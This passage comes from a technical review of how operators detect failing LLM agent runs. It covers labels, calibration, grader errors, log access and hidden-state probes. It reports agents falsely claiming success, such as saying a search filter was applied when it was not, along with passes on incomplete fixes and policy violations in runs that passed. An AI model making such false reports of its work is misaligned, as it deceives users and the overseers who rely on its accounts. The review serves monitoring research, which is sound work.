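Zhao, Gao and colleagues pooled 345,667 runs from 21 public sources, but 18,294 of these had a result and no trajectory, and 63,485 came from models outside the study's scope, mostly fine-tuned variants. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that public collections also differ in recording format, level of annotation detail and collection method. Zhao, Gao and colleagues converted the runs to a common format that replaces images with placeholders, so a detector for agents that work from screenshots would lose much of what those agents saw.

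Cleaning a collection can also remove failures. Zhao, Gao and colleagues dropped 21,820 runs with fewer than five usable steps because they contain too little behaviour for a study of agents' working styles. *SWE-Critix* dropped runs that exceeded 64,000 tokens or ended without a patch. Zhao, Li and colleagues, who studied how command-line agents fail, left out 1,197 runs that crashed or did not finish. These exclusions made sense for each study, but runs in which the agent gives up early, submits nothing or crashes are among those an operator most wants to catch, and the cleaned data would contain few of them to train a detector on.

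Nearly all of these runs come from benchmarks. Lin and colleagues argue that the scarcity of labelled runs resembling real deployments limits calibration, research on when to intervene, and the transfer of reliable confidence estimates to smaller models. They also note that final outcomes alone are enough to test a live monitor's calibration at every step, so an operator who stores complete runs and later learns their outcomes already has most of the data needed for this test.

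### What a few hundred labels can do

With few labelled runs, a simple model is usually the safer choice. With 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, the logistic model of Zhang and colleagues beat the two neural networks mentioned earlier and three flexible methods that used the same 48 features: another neural network, boosted decision trees and a Gaussian process. This doesn't establish 100 runs as a minimum, since the logistic model might do much better with thousands.

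Lin and colleagues directly measured what extra labels contribute. They fitted two models on part of their 300 HotpotQA runs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 400 different splits. One model predicted success from the step number, and the other corrected the agent's stated confidence to match observed success rates.

With only 25 labelled runs, both models were better calibrated than the raw stated confidence in about three-quarters of the splits, and with 200 they were better calibrated in almost all of them. But the AUROC of the step-number model stayed near 0.56 regardless of the number of labels, and the corrected confidence ranked runs no better than the raw confidence.

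Lin and colleagues conclude that labels improve calibration but not ranking. This result is largely due to the models they chose. A correction that turns 90% into 70% and 80% into 60% leaves the order of the runs unchanged, and a model whose only input is the step number can learn little more than this kind of correction. A model with more inputs can use labels to improve its ranking, as the logistic model did on SimpleQA.

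### How many successes a guarantee takes

An operator who lets a monitor abort runs may want a guarantee that it will let nearly all successful runs finish. Suppose that the operator tests it on n successful runs and it stops none of them. If the true share of successful runs that it lets finish is r, the chance of this result is rⁿ. When rⁿ is below 0.05, a clean test would be so unlikely that the operator can rule out that value of r at 95% confidence. The lowest value that remains possible satisfies rⁿ = 0.05, so the best rate the operator can certify is

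r = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successes this is 97.4%, the example that Ruan and colleagues give. No improvement to the monitor can raise it, because the formula already assumes a perfect test. Solving for n gives the number of successful runs that each target requires. The last column allows for one mistaken abort in the test:

| Share of successful runs that must finish | Successes needed, none stopped | Successes needed, one stopped |
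|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

It can take many more runs than the number of successes required. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs about 3,000 runs to produce 299 successes.

These runs must also be new. Ruan and colleagues choose the settings of their abort cascade from many combinations, and the chosen settings will look better on the data used to select them than they really are. They therefore fix the settings first and certify them once on separate runs. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so 299 successes from repeated attempts at a few tasks would support a weaker claim than 299 from different tasks.

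The same arithmetic applies to recall. To certify that a detector catches at least 90% of failures, an operator needs 29 failed runs, and the detector has to catch every one. If the agent fails 5% of the time, finding 29 failures takes about 580 labelled runs.

### Learning from successes alone

Naagarajan and Streif detect failures without using failure labels. They model normal behaviour from successful runs and score each new run by how far it departs from that model. The score uses the distance of the agent's hidden states from normal, the distance of its text from normal, and whether a tool returned an error. They put these three signals on a common scale and add them with equal weight. This gave an AUROC of 0.859, which rose only to 0.862 when they used failure labels to choose the weights.

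Both figures are somewhat too high because each successful run was scored against a reference that included it, which made it look more normal than it should. When Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of its own reference, the AUROC was 0.813, which they give as the value to expect in practice.

Failure labels added almost nothing to the training of this detector. But the method still needs outcome labels for successes, because it depends on what Naagarajan and Streif call trusted runs, which are successes that an operator can recognise from later results, such as a booking that exists in the database. Naagarajan and Streif also needed failure labels to check the assumption that sets the direction of each feature, which is that failed runs are less typical than successful ones.

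Labels are easiest to do without when an agent rarely fails. Naagarajan and Streif found that the hidden-state signal remained useful when about 30% of the supposedly successful runs were really failures, so an operator whose agent fails 5% of the time could perhaps treat all its runs as normal. The operator could then set the threshold to flag the most unusual 10% of runs, but would still have to label some of those to find out whether they had failed.

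The approach is weakest when the agent usually fails, because it needs successful runs for reference. Of the models that Naagarajan and Streif tried on τ-bench, only Llama 3.1 succeeded often enough to provide them. On τ²-bench, the successful runs were too few and too unrepresentative to give stable results.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use successful runs to find the steps that went wrong in a failed run. They represent each step by the average hidden state of a language model, reduced to 64 numbers, and train a small network to reconstruct how these numbers change during a successful run. A step's anomaly score is the squared distance between its actual and reconstructed values. Their method, OAT, flags a step if its score is higher than 80% of the scores in a separate set of successful runs.

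Yeh and colleagues had 103 successful runs by an agent with access to many tools, and used about 80 for training. They tested OAT on 88 failed runs using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to name the faulty steps | 0.181 |
| A random step | 0.255 |
| Two standard anomaly detectors | 0.411 |
| OAT | 0.435 |

The standard anomaly detectors score each step separately, without taking into account how the run develops. They performed almost as well as OAT, which suggests that most of the gain comes from learning what successful steps look like.

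OAT needs no step labels for training, but Yeh and colleagues marked the faulty steps in all 88 failures by hand to test it. They selected the successful runs using the benchmark's grades. The method also starts from a run already known to have failed, so an operator first needs an outcome label or a detector good enough to replace it.

### Borrowing labels from other tasks

An operator with no labelled runs could use a detector trained on someone else's. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their logistic model on one benchmark and applying it unchanged to another. The sources were SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The new targets included StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the result with borrowed labels, followed by the result of training on the target itself:

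| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.732 / 0.729 | 0.070 / 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.681 / 0.665 | 0.064 / 0.055 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 / 0.706 | 0.304 / 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.689 / 0.665 | 0.028 / 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.792 / 0.816 | 0.081 / 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.645 / 0.644 | 0.504 / 0.031 |

On HotpotQA, where the agent has to look up facts as it does in SimpleQA, labels from another benchmark worked as well as HotpotQA's own. On GPQA, which requires long scientific reasoning, both ranking and calibration were much worse with labels from another benchmark.

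On HLE, by contrast, the borrowed model ranked runs as well as the local one, but its probabilities were wrong by about 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. Much of the error may have a simpler cause, which is that a model trained on easier questions would predict far more successes than the agent achieves on HLE. Lowering all the probabilities together could correct that without changing the runs' ranking, and a modest number of local labels would be enough to estimate how far to lower them.

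On MATH500 the borrowed model lost a little of both. StrategyQA did well with either source, perhaps because its short answers resemble theirs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general model on seven pooled benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, the set of browsing and file-reading tasks. It had the lowest calibration error, 0.118 compared with 0.142 for a model trained on GAIA itself. But it had a lower AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686) and was less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.245 compared with 0.233. The general model's score was barely better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Pooling did give better calibration than training on a single other group of tasks, which led to errors of about 0.26.

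### Borrowing labels from other agents

A detector can also lose accuracy when the tasks stay the same and the agent changes. Vocabulary richness, Thakur's most consistent feature, was associated with the outcome in the same direction for every combination of model and scaffold, but the strength of the association varied more than threefold. It was strongest for Claude Opus 4.5 and weakest for GPT-5, both running in OpenHands. On the normal-curve assumption used earlier, the AUROCs would be about 0.70 and 0.56. An operator could have some confidence that the association will have the same direction for a new agent, but not that it will be strong enough to detect failures well.

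A fair test of whether a detector trained on other agents' logs works on a new agent has to keep the new agent out of the training data. *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts outcomes so that researchers can stop benchmark runs early, tests on one agent at a time and trains on the others. On Terminal-Bench, it also removes from the training data either every run with the same model or every run in the same scaffold, because a detector could otherwise learn the tested agent's behavior from similar agents.

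Cao used this design to check calibration on 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models. The predictor stopped a run once it was at least 95% confident of success or failure, and Cao compared that confidence with the run's outcome. For most pairs of unseen agents, the calibration errors were similar. The typical difference was about 2 percentage points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure.

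Calibration was much worse in two cases. The predictor was about 14 points too confident when predicting success for GPT-5 mini, and about 11 points too confident when predicting failure for Claude Opus 4.6. These errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the thresholds. A follow-up on Terminal-Bench did not reproduce them, partly because the predictor was never confident enough to predict success there. Calibration from other agents may therefore be adequate for most new agents, but an operator needs some labelled runs from a new agent to find out whether it is an exception.

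Poor transfer between domains can also be a sign of too few labels. In an early test by Naagarajan and Streif, a reference from one domain (airline or retail) seemed to fail in the other. They traced this failure to the very small number of successful retail runs. With more successful runs, the detector ranked runs about as well across domains as within them.

An operator's own labels can also go out of date. For example, the text detector's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. Naagarajan and Streif recommend calibrating the detector separately for each deployment and rechecking it periodically. An operator who replaces the agent's model or starts serving a different group of customers would need to label some new runs before relying on the old threshold.

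## Where do outcome labels come from, and how often are they wrong?

Labelling a run means deciding whether the agent succeeded at its task. Benchmarks mostly use automatic checks that their developers wrote in advance. An operator with customers rarely has such checks and has to rely on reviewers, another language model, or what the customers do next.

| Source of the label | Cost | What it gets wrong | When the verdict arrives |
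|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Writing tests for each task, then almost nothing per run | Rejects correct fixes that differ from the expected one, and passes incomplete fixes | Soon after the run |
| Final database state | Working out the correct state for each task | Misses broken rules and false statements that leave the data unchanged | At the end of the run |
| Reference answer | Writing one answer for each question | Rejects correct answers in different words | At the end of the run |
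| Human review | Expert time for every run | Reviewers disagree and can overlook details | When a reviewer gets to it |
| LLM judge | At least one model call per run | Accepts false claims of success | Within seconds |
| User behaviour | Almost nothing | Misses failures that users don't notice or report | From the next message to weeks later |

### Unit tests

SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's patch with tests that the project's developers added or changed when they fixed the same bug. Reusing these tests takes little work, but the developers wrote them to check one particular fix.

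OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

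In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. For one bug in the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the agent is given a description of only one.

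The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, but they could account for a much larger share of a strong agent's failures. The best models solved 80.9% of the tasks when OpenAI published the audit, which leaves about 95 failures. If many of those were on flawed tasks, a detector trained on the labels would partly learn to recognise flawed tasks.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from its training data on a later version of Django. The patch passed, but the model might not be able to solve an unfamiliar bug this way.

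OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher who made the final decisions judged 200 of them broken. Engineers judged 249 broken.

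Some of these flaws produce false successes. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main problem was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The figure in the agents' review was 4.1%. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

### Fixed rules for web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) measured how well automatic labels match experts' labels. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules check things like the agent's answer, the final web address or the content of a page.

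When these rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, for example, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails a correct answer written as a full sentence.

These errors don't affect all agents equally. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses their order. A detector trained on the rule-based labels for both models' runs could therefore learn to treat GPT-4o's style as a sign of failure.

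### Human reviewers and LLM judges

Expert labels contain errors too. A second expert labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. If both experts made mistakes independently and equally often, each mislabelled about 6% of the runs. Lù and colleagues had the annotators discuss ambiguous runs until they agreed, which probably removed some of these errors.

Reading long runs also takes a lot of time. The command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated contain more than 63,000 steps.

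An LLM judge costs much less, but none of the twelve that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%. Of the runs that the best judge, GPT-4o, marked as successful, 69.8% had succeeded. It caught 83.1% of the successful runs, so it missed fewer successes than the fixed rules did, but a larger share of its passes were wrong.

Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the agent repeatedly tried and failed to apply a search filter, then stated that it had applied it. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the basket, but the judge recorded a purchase. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may catch more of these errors.

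The judges that Advani tested on τ²-bench had the same weakness. Three of them rated runs with confident closing messages as much more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever had happened. This helps to explain why the judges were so poor at separating false successes from real ones. Lack of information about the task doesn't seem to be the cause, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the judges, had an AUROC of only 0.632 when the prompt included the full task specification. Its AUROC was 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message instead.

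How often a judge mislabels failures as successes probably depends on the agent. False claims of success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, so a judge that accepts such claims would mislabel a far larger share of the second model's failures.

A simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in the closing message did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This second comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test runs, compared with 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about 22% of the false successes in its test runs.

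The judge that Zhang and colleagues used to label their runs looks much better, at 90–95% agreement with human experts, but its task was easier. Their benchmarks mostly consist of questions with known answers, so grading largely means deciding whether two answers match. A judge of a customer-service run must determine whether a booking changed, often without access to the database.

Agreement can also be high just because most runs have the same outcome. On HLE, where probably about a tenth of the runs succeeded, a judge that labelled every run a failure would agree with the experts about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked a stratified sample, which may have reduced this problem.

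### What users do afterwards

A customer's reaction is the easiest evidence to collect about a deployed run. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) uses simple text rules to find customers who rephrase a request, correct the agent, ask for a human or thank the agent. These reactions are available as soon as the conversation ends, but they don't establish whether the task succeeded.

False success is especially hard to detect this way. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way may thank the agent and leave. Customer feedback then reveals the failure only if they complain when the refund doesn't arrive, perhaps weeks later, and the operator has to connect the complaint with the original run.

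### Successes that hide a bad process

A label can correctly record the outcome of a run without showing how the agent reached it. Sahoo and colleagues measure this for coding agents by comparing each run with other passing runs on the same task. They merge the other runs into a tree, in which runs share a branch while they take equivalent steps. They also label each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping.

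A run's score, from 0 to 100, depends mainly on how much of a known solution it covers and whether its stages come in a sensible order. Passing runs that score below 47 count as lucky passes. Of 1,136 passing runs by OpenHands agents, 122 (10.7%) fell into this group:

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, disorganised attempts until one works | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests don't catch | 41 |
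| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Only the 41 partial fixes, or 3.6% of all passing runs, suggest that the outcome label is wrong. Even these are uncertain, because Sahoo and colleagues identified them from features of the run rather than by testing the patches further. The 15 runs with a valid approach arguably shouldn't count as lucky.

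The 10.7% figure also depends on the cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues chose the cutoff in a pilot study because it best separated passing from failing runs on a related score. The rate of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63.1% of all lucky passes.

Database checks have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues found rule violations in 21 of 265 passing retail runs. Twelve broke the rule that the agent must look up an order and change it only if its status allows. Six broke the rule on where refunds may go.

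Most of these violations probably did little harm. The tools rejected at least one call in 16 of the 21 runs, so they may have blocked the forbidden action in those runs. Violations occurred in 19 of 94 failed runs (20%), compared with 8% of passing runs.

In one task, the customer preferred an exchange to a return if the agent couldn't do both. One agent started with the return, which blocked the exchange, and the run failed. Another made the exchange first and then attempted the return, although the order's status no longer allowed it. It broke the same rule as the first agent, but its run passed.

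An operator who cares how an agent reaches its result should record rule violations separately from the outcome. If a detector flags a run that succeeded despite breaking a rule, and the only label is "success", the flag counts as a false alarm, even if a reviewer would have wanted to see the run.

### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Suppose that a share a of the runs labelled failed really succeeded, and a share b of the runs labelled successful really failed. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

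measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2

The formula follows from the definition of AUROC, which compares one run labelled failed with one labelled successful. With a = b = 0.1 and a true AUROC of 0.80, the pairs divide as follows:

| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the run labelled failed scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| A failure and a success, both labelled correctly | 81% | 0.80 |
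| A failure and a success, with the labels swapped | 1% | 0.20 |
| Two failures or two successes | 18% | 0.50 |

The weighted average is 0.74, so the labels make the detector look worse than it is. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.90.

The shares a and b depend on both the agent's failure rate and the grader's accuracy. If half the runs fail and the grader mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a and b are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.77.

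If only 5% of runs fail, 1,000 runs contain 50 failures and 950 successes. The grader correctly labels about 47 of the failures, but it also labels about 47 of the successes as failures. Half of its failure labels are therefore wrong, and the measured AUROC drops to 0.65. A grader that agrees with experts 95% of the time can thus be good enough for a hard benchmark but poor for a deployed agent that rarely fails.

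The error rates from AgentRewardBench have a similar effect. If 30% of the runs really succeed, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.70 with labels from the fixed rules and 0.69 with labels from the GPT-4o judge. The judge labels more failures as successes and the rules label more successes as failures, but both lower the measured AUROC by nearly the same amount.

The formula no longer holds when the label and the detector make related mistakes. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed and end with a confident message. Of the 50 failures, 25 end with an admission of failure and 25 with a confident false claim. A judge that labels runs by the tone of the last message correctly labels the 25 failures that end with an admission, but passes the other 75 runs, 25 of which failed.

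A detector that also relied only on tone would agree with all of these labels, so its measured AUROC would be 1, although its true AUROC would be 0.75. A detector that identified all 50 failures would have a measured AUROC of only 0.83, because 25 of its correct alarms would count as false under these labels. An operator who used this judge's labels to compare the two would choose the worse detector.

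This risk applies to Advani's classifier, because the labels come partly from phrases in the closing message, which is also part of the classifier's input. Hiding the 30 most important of those words lowered its AUROC by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the message alone. But Advani compared these versions without keeping tasks separate between training and test data, so the scores may partly reflect recognition of the tasks. Keeping tasks separate lowered the main classifier's AUROC from 0.940 to 0.825.

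A second test, on the simulated apps of AppWorld, avoids any overlap in text. The agent records success or failure in a database, unit tests check the result, and the classifier reads only the sequence of tool calls. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.953 on new tasks. However, all the runs had failed, so it only separated false claims of success from admitted failures, while an operator needs to separate false claims from true ones.

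### Choosing which runs to label

Operators who can't review every run have to choose which ones to review. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 τ-bench runs. The first picked runs at random, and the second picked conversations with at least ten user messages. The third combined the customer reactions described above with signs of repetition, failed tool calls and loops. Detecting these signals doesn't require a model call.

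Three experts then judged whether each run gave a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. They didn't know how each run had been chosen, and a run counted as informative if at least two of them agreed that it was. The last column adjusts for the fact that the three samples contained different numbers of failures:

| Choice of runs | Failed runs | Informative runs | Informative, at the random sample's failure rate |
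|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 54 | 54.0% |
| Long conversations | 70 | 74 | 62.7% |
| Signals | 52 | 82 | 77.6% |

Choosing runs by signals was clearly better than choosing at random. An operator would review about 1.2 runs for each informative one, instead of 1.9. The overall difference between choosing by signals and choosing long conversations could be due to chance. The experts agreed only moderately on which runs were informative.

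The signals are much less useful as labels. Almost half of the runs they selected had succeeded, partly because the method also looks for good examples.

According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026), Google's AQuA analyses agents' production sessions, verifies recurring failure patterns, and searches the deployed code for their causes. After developers changed an agent's prompts, a replay of 32 sessions showed that the number bypassing seat selection fell from 15 to two, and the number omitting dietary preferences fell from seven to zero. The replay tests whether the repairs worked, but it doesn't measure how often AQuA's verdicts are wrong.

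Choosing runs because they look suspicious biases the training set. The signal-based sample had a failure rate of 52%, compared with 37% in the random one, so a detector trained on it would overestimate the risk of failure. If the samples differed only in their failure rates, a predicted risk of 50% would mean a true risk of about 35%, and the operator could correct all the probabilities with one adjustment.

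The selected runs also contain a different mix of failures from the full set, and a single adjustment can't correct that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals miss runs that are fluent and unremarkable but wrong. Suppose an agent has 60 failures with visible trouble and 40 without, and the signals select 55 of the first kind and five of the second. A detector that catches 90% of the visible failures and 10% of the others would have a recall of 83% on the selected runs but only 58% on all 100 failures.

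To avoid this, an operator can also label a random sample of the runs that raised no signal, as in the earlier recall example, and give those runs more weight in training. If the operator labels 90 of 900 such runs, each of the 90 counts ten times. The correction will be rough if the 90 contain only a few failures, but the training data will include failures that the signals missed.

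## What is lost when the observer sees only part of the agent?

Outcome labels are of little use if the log lacks the signals needed to predict them. An airline that runs its agent on another company's model can record the agent's tool calls and look up bookings in its own database. It can't see the model's hidden states, which exist only on the provider's servers, and the provider can't see the bookings. The two companies could therefore build different detectors for the same runs.

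### Levels of access

In the table, the provider is the company that serves the model, and the operator is the company that deploys the agent. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines is also the provider.

| What the observer sees | What the log must contain | Features it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The last message | Length, wording, stated confidence | Everyone, including the user |
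| Tool calls and results | Tool names, arguments, results, errors, times | Error rates, repetition, order of steps, checks of the answer against the results | The operator |
| Full reasoning text | Everything the model wrote before each action | Vocabulary richness, mismatches between plan and action | Anyone running an open model, or the provider of a closed one |
| Summarised reasoning | The summary and a count of reasoning tokens | Changes of plan, but not the original wording | Operators using some closed models |
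| Withheld reasoning | At most a count of reasoning tokens | The amount of reasoning at each step | Operators using other closed models |
| Log-probabilities | One number per token, ideally with the likeliest alternatives | Confidence at each step and how it changes | Anyone running an open model, and customers of some closed ones |
| Hidden states | Activation vectors for chosen tokens and layers | Distance from successful runs, trained classifiers | Whoever has the model's weights |
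| True state of the environment | Database contents, files or test results after the run | A direct check of the outcome | Whoever owns the database or file system |

An operator can have one kind of access without the others. If the airline knows which date the customer wanted, it can check after a run whether booking 123 has moved to 7 March, which is better evidence of success than any hidden state. But if an agent books a hotel through another company's website, its operator can't inspect the hotel's database and has to rely on the confirmation page.

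### What reaches the operator's log

Log-probabilities are often missing for closed models. Oh and colleagues note that most of the frontier models central to difficult agent benchmarks do not consistently provide them, though the researchers could measure them for GPT-4.1.

Losing access to log-probabilities may matter little if the observer would only average them. In the τ²-bench tests by Oh and colleagues, the average log-probability had a higher AUROC than the agent's stated confidence in two of four combinations of model and domain, and a lower one in the other two. On telecom tasks with GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.685 for stated confidence and 0.624 for average log-probability.

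Providers of closed models also often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. A summary can remove signs of failure. Thakur's looping agent repeated the same few words, but a two-sentence summary of its reasoning would use a normal range of words because another model would have written it.

Even an operator with access to the text may not be storing it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* are the closest thing to a common log format. They list the fields a program should record each time it calls a model or a tool. Under these conventions, the program doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive.

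| Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|
| Model name and settings | System instructions |
| Number of tokens read and written | Messages sent to the model |
| Reason the model stopped writing | Messages the model returned |
| Tool name | Tool arguments and results |
| Type of error, if any | Definitions of the available tools |

Suppose the airline keeps these default settings. If the agent skips the update to booking 123, the log shows a lookup with no update after it, and a detector could still flag the run. But if it moves the booking to 17 March instead of 7 March, the log looks exactly like that of a successful run. Three calls to the same tool could mean that the agent was stuck or that it checked three different orders.

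As of late November 2026, the list of available fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes a count of reasoning tokens and fields for an evaluation score, with labels such as "pass" and "fail". An operator could use the evaluation fields to store outcome labels alongside the runs. The list has no field for log-probabilities or hidden states, so an operator who wants to keep those has to add custom fields.

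### Comparing signals on the same runs

Measuring what hidden states add requires comparing them with other signals on the same runs. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) made this comparison in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, using three open models and three sets of coding tasks. The agents ran commands in a Linux shell (Bash), queried databases in SQL, or wrote and tested short Python functions, with at most ten turns per task. Programs checked the results, so the labels don't depend on a language-model judge.

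The comparison covers four detectors. The simplest uses the average probability of the tokens in a run. Another is HTC, the 48-feature method from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two use hidden states.

The Action Representation Probe (ARP) is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. It uses the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each action, just before the action runs. In Qwen-14B, this state is a vector of 5,120 numbers. ARP averages the vectors over the run's actions, then compresses the average to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which runs differ most. A logistic model converts these numbers into a probability of success.

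ARP leaves out the final "submit" command so that it can't simply learn what a submission looks like. It keeps the command only in runs where the agent does nothing but submit. Those runs may be easy to recognise, and most of them probably fail.

**Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD).** This method measures how the hidden state moves during the run. It compares the states at the end of the task description, the reasoning, the action and the feedback. For two successive states h₁ and h₂, one measure of movement is

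d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. LTD summarises such movements in 28 features. Another of these is path efficiency, the straight-line distance between the first and last states divided by the total distance travelled. If the state moves 3 units in one direction and then 4 units at a right angle to it, it has travelled 7 units and ended 5 from where it began, so the efficiency is 0.71. A state that circles back to its starting point has an efficiency of 0.

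Mammen and colleagues trained and tested all four detectors on the same divisions of the data. The table gives their AUROCs:

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Average probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen-14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen-14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
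| Qwen-7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen-7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

Methods that use hidden states come first in all nine settings: ARP in eight, and LTD in DeepSeek on Bash. The DeepSeek on Bash result is the least certain because that setting has only 45 successful runs. By the formula given earlier, a guessing detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 there.

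On average, replacing the mean token probability with HTC's features raises the AUROC by 0.14, and replacing HTC with ARP raises it by another 0.06. So an operator who has log-probabilities gains more from using them well than from also obtaining hidden states. Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a better detector, since LTD uses them and has the same average AUROC as HTC, 0.697.

Hidden states improved calibration less than they improved ranking, and gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in only three of the nine settings. For DeepSeek on Python tasks, the average probability had the lowest ECE (0.002), even though it ranked runs little better than chance.

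### Why the gap may be smaller in practice

The comparison leaves out the text log, which is the record most operators have. If the agent's last three SQL queries returned errors, anyone reading the log can see that the run is going badly. HTC uses only the token probabilities and the numbers of steps and tokens, so it detects those errors indirectly at best. ARP uses hidden states from a model that has processed the error messages. Some of its lead over HTC may therefore come from information that is also in the text log.

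Each agent also made only one attempt at each task, so ARP could score well partly by detecting hard questions. The models are small and old by late-2026 standards. Hidden states might be more or less informative about failure in a stronger model that fails for subtler reasons.

Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Hidden states were the best signal on SILENT-Bench, and in Ruan and colleagues' abort cascade they far outperformed five simple behavioural inputs. But PrefixGuard performed well with full step records and no internal states. Its tests didn't include hidden states, and Mammen and colleagues didn't test full step records, so the size of the performance gap between hidden states and full step records is still unknown.

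Reasoning text can also predict failure well when all of it is available. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, in *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, divide an agent's reasoning into chunks and place each chunk on a scale from broad planning to fine detail. A classifier using the shape of this sequence predicted SWE-agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

They also used the scores to reject weak attempts from DeepSeek-V3.2, which answered each science olympiad question five times. This raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%, while perfect selection among the five attempts would have reached about 83%. This result is better evidence than the pooled AUROC because it compares attempts at the same question. However, the method failed on reasoning from Qwen3-30B and on multiple-choice science questions, so operators would have to test it on their own agent first.

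### Recomputing hidden states later

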